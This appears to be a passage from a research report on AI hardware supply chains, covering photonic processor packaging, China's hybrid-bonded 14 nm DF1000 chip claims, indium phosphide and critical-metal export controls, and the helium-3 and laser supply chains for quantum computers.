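Lightelligence's next product, a 2025 accelerator card, added through-silicon vias (TSVs). When two dies are simply bonded face to face, connections to the outside have to fit around the edge of the smaller die, whereas vias can go straight through it. Lightelligence's *PACE 2* describes a card with a 128 × 128 optical matrix and more than 40,000 photonic devices, compared with 64 × 64 and 16,000 in PACE. The optical core runs at 1 GHz, which works out at about 32 TOPS. It accepts 4-bit inputs, whereas PACE accepted only zeros and ones.

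The electronic die also has its own digital accelerator, which can handle 8-bit numbers and reaches another 32 TOPS, so half of the card's peak speed comes from ordinary digital logic. The card's total peak is still only about a tenth of the A100's rated 8-bit speed.

Liu and colleagues expect TSVs and hybrid bonding to allow still denser photonic systems. But PACE and Envise are slow because their optical devices and weighting circuits take up too much room, not because they have too few connections.

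### Lasers, fibres and temperature

**Attaching the laser** can mean mounting it on the chip or bringing in its light through a fibre. GlobalFoundries still lists on-die lasers as in development. Converge Digest reports that the company has also bonded tiny LEDs onto driver circuits as on-chip light sources. Interferometers, however, need the more coherent light of a laser.

**Attaching fibres** to a chip requires aligning them to within about a micrometre. The light-carrying core of a standard fibre is about 9 µm wide, while a silicon waveguide is less than half a micrometre wide, so the chip also needs a structure that widens the beam. Grooves etched into the chip can hold the fibres in position, so the assembler does not have to send light through them while searching for the best alignment. GlobalFoundries offers these grooves and detachable connectors, which make it easier to test a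 chip before final assembly.

Lightmatter's Passage M1000, an optical interposer for linking other companies' chips, has 256 fibres on more than 4,000 mm², according to PIC Magazine's *Lightmatter announces Passage M1000 3D photonic superchip*. At a spacing of 127 µm, those fibres would take up over 3 cm of edge. A photonic processor that receives its data electrically needs far fewer, because its fibres only bring in laser light.

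**Holding the temperature steady** is harder when a hot electronic die sits against the optics. A one-degree change shifts the resonance of a silicon microring by roughly 10 GHz, which is about the full width of the resonance for a ring that handles 1 billion samples a second. PACE uses a thermoelectric cooler, a small solid-state heat pump. Liu and colleagues say its design is less sensitive to temperature because the light waves have to stay in step only over short distances.

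### Who can do the work

Flip-chip bonding is a routine service offered by ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, and the large Chinese packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Fewer companies can also attach fibres and lasers in volume. GlobalFoundries does photonic packaging and testing at its centre in Malta, New York, and has a packaging research centre in Singapore. It worked with Amkor on the M1000.

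TSMC leads in the largest interposers. Its packages are due to grow from 5.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, according to the research group Epoch AI. Capacity for this kind of packaging became scarce when demand for AI chips rose sharply in 2023, and it probably remained scarce in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output rose from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, while the packages also got bigger. The shortage has little effect on a company that needs a few thousand flip-chip packages.

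Epoch AI identifies HBM, not packaging, as the bottleneck in 2026 for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Packaging matters more to Huawei's later plans. The company wants to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028, but its foundry's transistors are likely to become only about 20% denser. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both are risky, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect and a failed package wastes all the good dies inside it.

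US equipment controls focus more on making the dies than on joining them. Flip-chip bonders are common and have many uses. Hybrid bonders have fewer suppliers, notably BESI of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria, so a future control on them could hurt Chinese chipmakers. But the Chinese memory maker YMTC has used hybrid bonding for years to join the storage and logic wafers of its flash chips.

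### The claim that 14 nm chips can match 4 nm GPUs

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made the bold claim that Chinese 14 nm logic hybrid-bonded to 18 nm DRAM could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs. The claim comes from a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. The logic would be "software-defined", meaning that it rearranges its circuits for each task so that fewer sit idle.

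Wei's figures were 120 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations a second) at about 60 W, or 2 TFLOPS per watt. He also said that a computing centre capable of 10²¹ operations a second would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture and cost 57% as much. Such a centre would need about 8.3 million chips at 120 TFLOPS each, and they would draw about 500 megawatts before cooling.

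The claim assumes that moving data takes up so much of a GPU's time and energy that closer memory can make up for slower, less efficient transistors. It also assumes that Chinese factories can make and bond both dies with good yields, and that customers will give up CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Wei himself called a major weakness for any rival.

Critics quickly pointed out that the design's 120 TFLOPS isn't much. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025) notes that Nvidia's A100 from 2020 reaches 312 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design hypothetical and adds that Nvidia's B200 delivers 8.3 TFLOPS per watt.

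The size of the efficiency gap depends on the precision Wei had in mind, which he didn't give. The B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the B200 delivers about a quarter as much, or roughly 2 TFLOPS per watt. Wei's chip would match that if his figure is also for 16-bit numbers, which is hard to believe of 14 nm transistors. If his figure is for 4-bit numbers, his chip would be about a quarter as efficient as the B200.

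The 85% energy saving probably isn't a saving over Nvidia's chips. At 2 TFLOPS per watt, an 85% saving implies a baseline of 0.3 TFLOPS per watt, but Nvidia's A100 already reaches about 0.8 with 16-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware says that Wei compared the chip's efficiency with that of Intel's Xeon processors, which would explain the low baseline.

### The DF1000

In July 2026 Wei's company, Dongfang Suanxin, unveiled a product based on this idea, the DF1000, a 14 nm processor with DRAM stacked on it by hybrid bonding. The company reports 520 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and 6.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia's future challenger?*).

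| Chip | 16-bit TFLOPS | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 7 nm | 312 | 2.0 TB/s | 156 |
| DF1000, 14 nm | 520 | 6.4 TB/s | 81 |
| H100, 5 nm-class | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |

If these figures hold up, the DF1000 is much better than the chip Wei described in 2025. It would have a little over half the H100's computing speed and nearly twice its memory bandwidth, which suits generating text with large language models. Reading a 70-gigabyte model from memory would take 11 milliseconds, compared with 21 on an H100.

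The bandwidth is the more plausible of the two numbers. Reaching 6.4 terabytes a second takes about 51,000 data connections, each carrying 1 billion bits a second. They would fit in 5 mm² with hybrid bonds 10 µm apart. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* that the company claims a spacing of less than a micrometre, but the chip doesn't need such fine bonds to reach its rated bandwidth.

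The computing speed is more surprising, because a 14 nm die holds roughly a third as many transistors as a 7 nm die of the same size, yet the DF1000 supposedly outperforms the A100 by two-thirds. It may contain several large dies, in which case it would probably use a lot of power. The headline specifications don't include power consumption, which is usually the biggest disadvantage of an older node.

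Memory capacity could be another weakness of bonding DRAM to a processor. Alibaba and the Chinese memory designer UniIC had bonded DRAM to logic by 2022, in a chip that stored 64 megabits per square millimetre (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2022, *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm2 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding*). At that density, one layer of DRAM over an 800 mm² processor would hold only 6.4 gigabytes. Even with DRAM three times as dense, a 70-gigabyte model would need four layers or four processors. DRAM also loses its charge faster when it is hot, so memory on top of a busy processor needs more frequent refreshing.

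Extra layers also reduce yield. When a factory bonds whole wafers, it can't remove the bad dies first. If 80% of the logic dies and 90% of the DRAM dies work, at most about 72% of the pairs will, and a second DRAM layer would lower that to about 65%. Wei acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields and said that limited access to advanced nodes remains the ultimate ceiling on performance, according to TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026).

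Production is only beginning. The company expected its first shipments by the end of 2026, and in October it was planning to deliver a cluster of about a thousand cards by then, according to NetEase's *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026). A thousand DF1000s would have about the same rated computing speed as 530 H100s. TrendForce reports that a successor twice as fast was due in the fourth quarter, but in China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026), Wei said the next generation would only finish its design phase by the end of the year, so volume production of the successor before 2027 looks unlikely.

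Another Shanghai company, Guangyu Xinchen, says it has begun deploying its own stacked-memory processors in volume, which are for devices outside data centres (Hsiao, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip...*, 2026).

### A new chokepoint or a way around the old one?

Packaging today's photonic processors is more an engineering problem than a chokepoint. They can use solder bumps that many companies, including Chinese ones, know how to make. Lasers, fibres and cooling add cost and reduce yield, but none of them requires a leading-edge fab.

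Hybrid bonding eases the HBM bottleneck much more than the lithography one. It lets a chipmaker get high bandwidth from ordinary DRAM, but makes the chipmaker dependent on bonding yields and a few toolmakers. It doesn't make the transistors more efficient, so a 14 nm processor still needs more silicon and power than a leading-edge one to do the same arithmetic.

Companies with access to better transistors can stack dies too. The American company d-Matrix is combining DRAM with TSMC's 4 nm logic and aiming for 100 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack layers of 1.6 nm-class logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) suggests that memory makers may soon compete more on stacking and bonding than on shrinking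 features. Packaging can therefore make Chinese chips considerably more useful without necessarily narrowing their gap with chips that use better transistors.

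## Trade and supply records for specialty materials

Photonic and analog chips need several materials that ordinary logic chips use sparingly or not at all. China produces most of the world's supply of some of them and has restricted exports since 2023. A shift to this hardware could therefore replace dependence on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory with dependence on Chinese metals and wafers. How much that matters depends on how much of each material a chip needs and which production steps are hard to copy.

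### Indium phosphide and the laser shortage

Silicon guides light well but barely emits any. In a semiconductor that makes a good laser, an electron that drops to a lower energy level releases the lost energy as light. In silicon, the electron must also change its momentum, so nearly all the energy turns into heat. Manufacturers therefore build the lasers for silicon photonics on wafers of indium phosphide (InP).

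Indium comes mostly from zinc ore. *Indium* (Crangle, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, estimates that China refined 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes in 2025. South Korea refined 180 tonnes and Japan 65.

China's position in finished wafers is harder to judge. *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026) puts China's share at only about 10%. That can hardly include the output of AXT, one of the largest suppliers, which is a Californian company but makes its wafers in China. The other main suppliers, Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals, are Japanese. China therefore looks much stronger if one counts the factories on its soil, where Chinese export licences apply, rather than the factories its companies own.

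China began requiring export licences for InP in February 2025, and AXT received its first permits in late June, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

| Quarter | Total revenue | InP revenue | Export permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $18.0 million | $3.6 million | None until late June |
| Q3 2025 | $28.0 million | $13.1 million | First full quarter with permits |
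| Q4 2025 | $23.0 million | – | Fewer than expected |
| Q1 2026 | $26.9 million | $13.6 million | Slightly more than expected |
| Q2 2026 | $47.6 million | $30.7 million | – |
| Q3 2026 | $73.4 million | $54.3 million | – |

AXT forecast revenue of $27 million to $30 million for the fourth quarter of 2025 but fell short. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes the shortfall mainly to missing Chinese export permits. North America's share of AXT's revenue fell from 6% to 1% in the year to early 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, more than half of AXT's revenue came from China, where its customers need no export permit.

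The later growth came mostly from data centres, which use lasers to send data between AI chips. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that by autumn AXT was rationing its wafers among all its customers and had more than $500 million of unfilled orders. AXT's revenue grew faster than its output, though, because prices rose and customers switched to larger, more expensive wafers.

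Lasers are scarce as well. Michael Hurlston, chief executive of the American laser maker Lumentum, said in July 2026 that his company was shipping over 30% less than customers wanted and that the InP shortage would be worse than the memory shortage, according to 许, in *“InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告*. A laser maker has reasons to talk up a shortage, but Lumentum has also prepaid AXT $43.5 million to reserve wafers under a contract that runs to the end of 2031. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and its rival Coherent, which together hold most of the world's InP capacity.

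It's hard to separate the effect of the licences from that of demand. In June, *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) blamed China's controls for shortages, delays and soaring prices. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reported that by late August China had eased some of the controls on wafers, but the shortage was still severe and buyers were signing long contracts to secure supply. Looser licensing alone would therefore probably not end the shortage.

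Photonic processors would compete for the same lasers. Lightmatter's Envise needs 1.6 watts of light, or 16 lasers if each supplies 100 milliwatts. About 30 Envise processors match the rated 8-bit speed of one H100, so matching a million H100s would take about 480 million lasers. Hurlston says that Nvidia and the big cloud companies already order lasers by the hundreds of millions, and that the industry can't keep up. A large photonic computing industry would add similar demand, unless its processors became much faster per watt of light.

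### Wafers for the optical circuits

**Silicon-on-insulator (SOI)** wafers are the usual starting point for silicon photonics. They have a thin film of silicon on a layer of glass that stops light from leaking out of the waveguides. The French company Soitec, the leading supplier, injects hydrogen into a silicon wafer to a set depth, bonds it to a second wafer, and heats the pair until a thin film splits off. Shin-Etsu of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan also make SOI wafers, and Simgui in Shanghai has produced 200 mm wafers under a licence from Soitec.

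China has some domestic supply of wafers in a size that fits the photonics line at CUMEC in Chongqing. But the number of wafers a company ships doesn't indicate the evenness of their silicon film, which matters a lot for interferometers.

**Thin-film lithium niobate (TFLN)** wafers come from a similar splitting process. The best-known supplier is NanoLN in Jinan, China, and many Western research groups have built modulators on its wafers. NGK Insulators of Japan also makes TFLN wafers. The TFLN chip line in Wuxi can buy its wafers within China. Of the wafers covered here, TFLN gives China its clearest advantage, although the market is still small and foreign suppliers could expand.

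**Barium titanate** changes its refractive index much more than lithium niobate does for the same voltage, so modulators can be shorter. The compound is cheap and common, since makers of ceramic capacitors use it in bulk. But growing it on silicon as a nearly perfect crystal film is difficult, and only a few companies do it, including Lumiphase of Switzerland and PsiQuantum of the United States. Barium mining statistics don't measure the ability to grow these films.

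### Germanium, gallium, tellurium and antimony

The table gives USGS estimates for 2025. The shares are for refined metal, except that the gallium figure covers low-purity metal and the antimony figure covers mining.

| Metal | Use in these devices | World output | China's share | Average price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | Laser wafers | 1,100 tonnes | 70% | $370–390 |
| Gallium | Lasers and LEDs | 900 tonnes | 99% | $580 |
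| Germanium | Light detectors, phase-change cells | Not reliably known | Largest producer | $4,100 |
| Tellurium | Phase-change cells, coolers | 1,000 tonnes | 80% | $150 in Europe |
| Antimony | Phase-change cells | 110,000 tonnes | 36% | $55 |

Gallium has the most concentrated supply. Almost all of it is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, lists only Japan and Russia as producers besides China, with 9 tonnes between them. China's dominance seems to result more from low prices than from geology. Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine are thought to have about 100 tonnes of idle annual capacity, while the United States uses only 19 tonnes a year. Companies have also announced new projects in countries including Australia, Canada and Greece.

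Germanium's price rose from $3,150 per kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Tolcin also warns that most producers don't publish their output and that the available estimates are difficult to verify, so the world's dependence on China can't be estimated with much confidence. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia and the United States also process or recycle germanium.

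Flanagan (2026) estimates in *Tellurium* that most tellurium goes into solar panels and another 15% into thermoelectric devices. These devices include the kind of cooler that Lightelligence's PACE uses. A cooler a few centimetres wide can hold a few grams of tellurium, over a hundred times as much as a whole wafer of phase-change memory.

China's share of antimony mining understates its influence. Russia and Tajikistan together mine more antimony than China, according to *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026), but China supplied 66% of US antimony oxide imports from 2021 to 2024.

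### China's export controls

China introduced its controls in stages and has since suspended part of them.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium |
| August 2024 | Restrictions on antimony announced |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| February 2025 | Export licences for indium and tellurium |
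| November 2025 | Ban on exports to the United States suspended for one year |
| November 2026 | Suspension extended for two months |

Besides raw metal, the February 2025 rules cover InP, as well as the indium compounds that factories use to grow laser layers and the related production technology, according to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026). A foreign company that wanted to copy a Chinese wafer plant would therefore have to do without both Chinese wafers and Chinese technology.

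The suspension was due to end on November 27, 2026. Three days earlier, China's commerce ministry extended it to January 27, 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Analysts said the new date roughly fits the current trade truce, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America story carried by Alaska Native News. A two-month extension gives American buyers little certainty, and the ban will return if Beijing takes no further action.

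The suspension is also limited in scope. A separate ban on sales to the US military and for military uses remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspended clause doesn't mention indium or tellurium, so suspending it doesn't ease the supply of materials for lasers. Lifting the ban on gallium and germanium only returns American buyers to the earlier licensing system.

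While it lasted, the ban raised prices but didn't stop the United States from importing more gallium and antimony than before. Gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, and imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes. Imports of germanium metal fell by 67%, to 7 tonnes, but imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers wanted to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods. The total germanium content of the two fell by about a quarter. The import totals don't show how much of this metal Chinese producers had made and sold through other countries.

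China's licences affected other customers too. It exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal worldwide in the first nine months of 2023, but only 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. Its exports of unwrought indium were 72% lower in September 2025 than a year earlier. Tellurium licences typically took 45 days, and the European price of tellurium rose by 84% in 2025.

### How little metal a chip needs

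These figures are less alarming than they look, because a chip contains little of these metals. The next table shows how much metal is in a laser wafer 100 mm across and 0.625 mm thick, a 150 mm gallium arsenide wafer, and thin films that cover an entire 300 mm silicon wafer. The germanium film is one micrometre thick and the phase-change film is 50 nm thick.

| Metal | Where it is | Amount per wafer | Cost at 2025 prices |
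|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | InP laser wafer | 19 g | $7 |
| Gallium | Gallium arsenide wafer | 31 g | $18 |
| Germanium | Detector film | 0.38 g | $1.50 |
| Tellurium | Phase-change film | 0.014 g | Less than a cent |
| Antimony | Phase-change film | 0.005 g | Less than a cent |

Factories waste a good deal of material, so they have to buy more than this. They also etch away most of each film, so the finished chips contain less. Even with 90% waste, the germanium would add about $15 to a silicon wafer that costs thousands of dollars. The HERMES chips for a 70-billion-weight language model would fill about 34 wafers and contain less than half a gram of tellurium.

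Lasers need more metal, but still very little. If each laser takes up half a square millimetre and half of them work, making 480 million working lasers would take about 61,000 wafers, each 100 mm across. Those wafers would contain just over a tonne of indium. Refiners outside China produce around 330 tonnes a year and have roughly 250 tonnes of spare capacity. Japan and South Korea also recover indium from the scrap of display manufacturing, which uses most of the world's supply.

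A country could stockpile enough of these metals for years of photonic chip production at modest cost. An embargo would hurt makers of solar panels, infrared lenses and flame retardants much more than makers of AI chips. Designers can also avoid some of the metals, for example by replacing phase-change memory with flash or RRAM. The metal in the laser is harder to avoid. Some gallium arsenide lasers emit at suitable infrared wavelengths, but switching to them would replace a metal of which China refines 70% with gallium, of which it produces 99%.

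### Why wafers give more leverage than metal

A supply of indium is useful to laser makers only if a producer can turn it into good indium phosphide crystals. 华尔街见闻's *磷化铟，再发预警* describes the process. The producer purifies the indium and phosphorus to 99.9999% and reacts them under high pressure, at more than 1,062 °C on the indium side and about 560 °C on the phosphorus side. It then melts the compound again and slowly pulls out a single crystal. Phosphorus tends to boil out of the melt, so the producer covers the surface with liquid boron oxide and closely controls the pressure and temperature. Mistakes leave defects in the crystal, which can ruin the lasers built on it.

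Trade records count these wafers by weight, number or value and don't include defects, so they would not distinguish a Chinese wafer that a laser maker has approved from one it would reject. Wang sees qualification as China's weak point, because the country has plenty of indium but too little wafer capacity qualified for data-centre lasers. Even AXT, which has years of experience, is only now moving its six-inch wafers into pilot production.

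Wafer-making skill takes time to build, so China's export licensing of finished indium phosphide (InP) wafers gives it more leverage than its control of indium. Jutta Meier, the chief executive of IQE, a British company that grows laser layers on such wafers, calls access to them a main risk for the industry. China can already use this leverage to slow the construction of data centres with ordinary GPUs, because they need InP lasers. Photonic computing would mainly increase the number of lasers that depend on these wafers.

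Chinese companies also make two-thirds of the world's supply of transceivers that turn electrical signals into light, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2026 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers, which would have raised costs for American cloud companies. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that the Chinese products had avoided the restrictions by mid-September.

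The United States also has leverage, because Lumentum and Coherent make many of the fastest lasers. A Chinese maker of photonic processors could get its metals and TFLN wafers at home and wouldn't need EUV for the optics. It would still need lasers, either from American and Japanese suppliers or from Chinese ones whose wafers AXT is rationing. An American competitor would have easier access to lasers, but some of them would be made from Beijing wafers that need a Chinese export licence.

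## The supply chain of quantum computers

Quantum computers depend on EUV even less than photonic processors do, because factories can make most quantum chips on old production lines. But they don't offer a way around the AI chip controls today, because no quantum computer trains or runs large AI models. No result from 2026 has changed that.

As a rough estimate, a machine with 1,000 superconducting qubits that performs 500 two-qubit gates at once, every 100 nanoseconds, would perform 5 billion gates a second. Even if it needed only one gate to load each bit, it would take nearly two minutes to load 70 billion 8-bit weights. An H100 reads the same weights from its memory in 21 milliseconds. Measuring the qubits also destroys their state, so the quantum machine would have to load the data again for every run.

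The supply chain matters in the longer term because it shows which inputs could become scarce if quantum computers ever became useful for AI.

### What each kind of machine needs

Companies are pursuing five main kinds of qubit. CSIS's *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure* points out that they need different materials, manufacturing processes and suppliers.

| Machine | The qubit | Main purchases | Temperature of the hardware |
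|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | A circuit without electrical resistance | Dilution refrigerator, microwave electronics, cables, amplifiers | About 0.02 K |
| Silicon spin | A single electron in silicon | The same, plus purified silicon | 0.02 to 1 K |
| Trapped-ion | A charged atom in an electric field | Narrow-linewidth lasers, vacuum chambers, trap chips | Room temperature to a few kelvin |
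| Neutral-atom | An uncharged atom in a beam of light | Powerful stable lasers, vacuum chambers, light modulators, cameras | Room temperature |
| Photonic | A single particle of light | Low-loss optical chips, fast switches, photon detectors | 2 to 4 K for the detectors |

Silicon spin quantum computers need purified silicon because about 5% of the atoms in ordinary silicon are silicon-29, whose magnetic nuclei disturb the electrons. Builders therefore buy silicon that is almost entirely silicon-28, which Just Security lists among the exotic materials that pose a supply-chain challenge for quantum hardware.

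A commentary from the Hoover Institution argues that cryogenics, photon detection and control chips could each produce a supplier as dominant as ASML, but that none has emerged yet. Different kinds of quantum computer need different parts, so a shortage of cryogenic refrigerators would hardly affect a company that traps atoms with lasers. However, one kind of machine can still depend heavily on a few suppliers.

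### How a dilution refrigerator cools

A typical superconducting qubit absorbs microwaves at about 5 GHz. Heat can also excite it, and the chance rises steeply with temperature, from about six in a million at 0.02 K to about one in 12 at 0.1 K. The higher rate would ruin any calculation.

Coolers called pulse tubes first cool the equipment to about 4 K by compressing and expanding helium gas. A dilution refrigerator then cools it further with a liquid mixture of helium-3 and the much more common isotope helium-4. Below about 0.9 K, the mixture separates into an upper layer of almost pure helium-3 and a lower layer of helium-4 with about 6% helium-3.

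Helium-3 atoms absorb heat when they cross from the upper layer into the lower one, much as water absorbs heat when it evaporates. To keep them crossing, a pump removes helium-3 from the lower layer through a warmer chamber, where it evaporates far more readily than helium-4. The refrigerator then cools the gas, turns it back into liquid and returns it to the upper layer. In the ideal case the cooling power is

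Q = 84 × n × T²

where Q is in watts, n is the flow of helium-3 in moles a second and T is the temperature in kelvin. A flow of one thousandth of a mole a second removes 34 microwatts (µW) at 0.02 K. Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing*, give 20 to 30 µW for today's large refrigerators.

Cooling power rises with the square of the temperature, so running the qubits at 0.04 K instead of 0.02 K would provide four times as much cooling from the same flow of helium-3. But heat would then excite about one qubit in 400, so builders can't save much helium-3 this way unless they also change the qubits.

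*Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (2026) reports that a typical refrigerator contains about 18 litres of helium-3, measured as a gas. That is less than three grams, and the refrigerator recycles it indefinitely unless it leaks. Larger machines need more, and MP-IDSA's *A Helium Shock to India’s Quantum Technology Ambitions* gives a range of 10 to 100 litres.

### Who makes the refrigerators

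Bluefors of Helsinki is the market leader, with close to 2,000 systems installed, which it says is several times as many as its rivals have. In 2025 it had revenue of €217 million and an operating profit of more than €38 million, according to *DevCo raises €1.1bn fund to grow Finnish quantum cooling firm Bluefors* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bluefors also owns Cryomech, an American maker of the coolers that go inside its machines.

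Other makers include Maybell Quantum in Colorado and Oxford Instruments in Britain, which agreed in 2025 to sell this business to the American company Quantum Design. China has several makers, such as Hefei Zhileng.

Bluefors's revenue is tiny compared with ASML's, but expertise matters more than size in making a supplier a chokepoint. A reliable dilution refrigerator is hard to build, because a single misplaced wire can let in enough heat to disrupt it. Still, several companies in different countries can make one, while only ASML sells EUV machines.

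### Helium-3 from nuclear weapons

Nearly all helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Half of any stock of tritium turns into helium-3 in 12.3 years, so a kilogram yields about 400 litres in its first year. Nobody can speed up the decay, so getting more helium-3 from this source requires making more tritium.

The US Department of Energy extracts helium-3 from the weapons programme's tritium stores at its Savannah River Site, and an interagency group decides how much each federal user gets, according to the department's *Isotope R&D and Production FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Canada collects helium-3 from the Darlington nuclear power station. Russia was once a major supplier, but Western buyers have largely avoided it since 2022.

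*Managing Critical Isotopes* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 576 shipments of stable isotopes from Savannah River in fiscal years 2020 to 2025. Most were presumably helium-3, but the count doesn't include volumes, so it doesn't show how much helium-3 was shipped. GAO also found that the Department of Energy still doesn't forecast demand for isotopes systematically. In 2011, GAO had found that the government was slow to respond to an earlier helium-3 shortage because no office was responsible for managing the gas.

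Estimates of world helium-3 production differ widely. Croot and colleagues say it was around 10,000 litres a year for many years, while MP-IDSA gives 22,000 to 30,000. PostQuantum's *Quantum Systems Integration* puts demand at 40,000 to 60,000 litres, including demand from medical imaging, neutron detectors and fusion research, and says that users are drawing down stockpiles to cover the shortfall.

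Quantum computers don't yet need a large share of the world's helium-3. If every Bluefors system held 18 litres, all those installed since the company was founded in 2008 would contain 36,000 litres, or between one and four years of world production. Larger machines would need a larger share. According to Croot and colleagues, IBM has shown that a 1,000-qubit system can work with about one litre for every 25 qubits. The table assumes that this ratio stays the same.

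| Qubits | Helium-3 needed | Share of 10,000 litres a year | Share of 30,000 litres a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 litres | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 4,000 litres | 40% | 13% |
| 1 million | 40,000 litres | 400% | 133% |

### What prices and contracts show

MP-IDSA puts the price of helium-3 at $2,500 to $3,000 a litre in 2026, with a wait of 6 to 12 months. Physics Today reported about $2,400 more than a decade ago, so the price has fallen after inflation. The lack of a price rise doesn't rule out a shortage, because the US government has subsidized the gas and rations part of the supply. The long wait is probably better evidence of tight supply. At $2,500 a litre, 18 litres cost $45,000, less than a tenth of the price of a $600,000 refrigerator.

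The helium crisis of March 2026 was mostly a separate problem because it affected the supply of helium-4, which photonic quantum computers and ordinary chip factories also use. Iranian drone strikes shut a gas plant in Qatar, which produces a third of the world's helium, and spot prices in India rose by 70% to 100%.

Refrigerator makers have signed contracts for helium-3 from the Moon, where the solar wind has deposited it in the soil. Bluefors agreed in September 2025 to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from the Seattle start-up Interlune between 2028 and 2037, according to The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Enters Deal to Secure Lunar Helium-3 Supply From Interlune* (2025). CIM Magazine values the deal at over $300 million, or about $3,000 a litre if Bluefors takes the full amount. Maybell plans to buy thousands of litres a year from 2029 to 2035. The Department of Energy has ordered three litres,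 according to Space Insider's *Interlune Announces Two Buyers of Moon-Mined Helium-3*.

The full Bluefors order would fill about 550 typical refrigerators a year, around five times the company's average installation rate so far. The contract is therefore good evidence that Bluefors expects demand to grow, but much weaker evidence that Interlune will deliver the gas. Ten thousand litres weigh only 1.3 kg, yet Interlune would have to process more than 130,000 tonnes of lunar soil a year to extract that much, assuming a concentration of 10 parts per billion, which is towards the high end of what Apollo samples contained.

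The technology is at an early stage. NASA has given Interlune $6.9 million for an instrument that will heat lunar soil on the Moon and measure the gases it releases, which nobody has done before. The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA Awards $6.9 Million Contract for First-Ever In-Situ Lunar Volatile Gas Measurements* gives a target launch date of 2028, the year deliveries to Bluefors are due to begin.

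Interlune may have more success on Earth first. In July 2026 it reported separating 99% pure helium-3 from ordinary helium, and it plans to increase production before mining the Moon (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Редчайший гелий-3 научились извлекать из обычного гелия*).

Another option is to cool without helium-3. All About Industries' *New Alloy Cools Quantum Chips Without Helium-3* reports that Chinese researchers reached 0.106 K in February 2026 with an alloy of europium, cobalt and aluminium that cools when they remove a magnetic field. That is a record for this kind of material but still too warm for ordinary superconducting qubits. MP-IDSA says the alternatives to helium-3 are good enough for testing chips but lack the power to cool a complete quantum computer.

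### Lasers and control electronics

Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines don't need helium-3, but they need lasers with very stable frequencies, because an atom responds only to light of particular frequencies. The calcium ion, a common qubit, absorbs light at 729 nm, or 411 trillion cycles a second. If the laser's frequency varies by 1,000 cycles a second, the light's phase becomes unpredictable after about a third of a millisecond, which causes errors in the qubit. The best systems hold the frequency to within about one cycle a second by locking the laser to a pair of mirrors a fixed distance apart.

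Laser suppliers include Toptica and Menlo Systems of Germany, M Squared of Scotland and Vescent of the United States. Most of their lasers use gallium arsenide, gallium nitride or special crystals, so the shortage of indium phosphide affects them less than it affects data centres. None of these lasers needs EUV. The difficulty lies in achieving the exact wavelength, stability and power, and a machine with thousands of atoms needs much more light than one with a few dozen.

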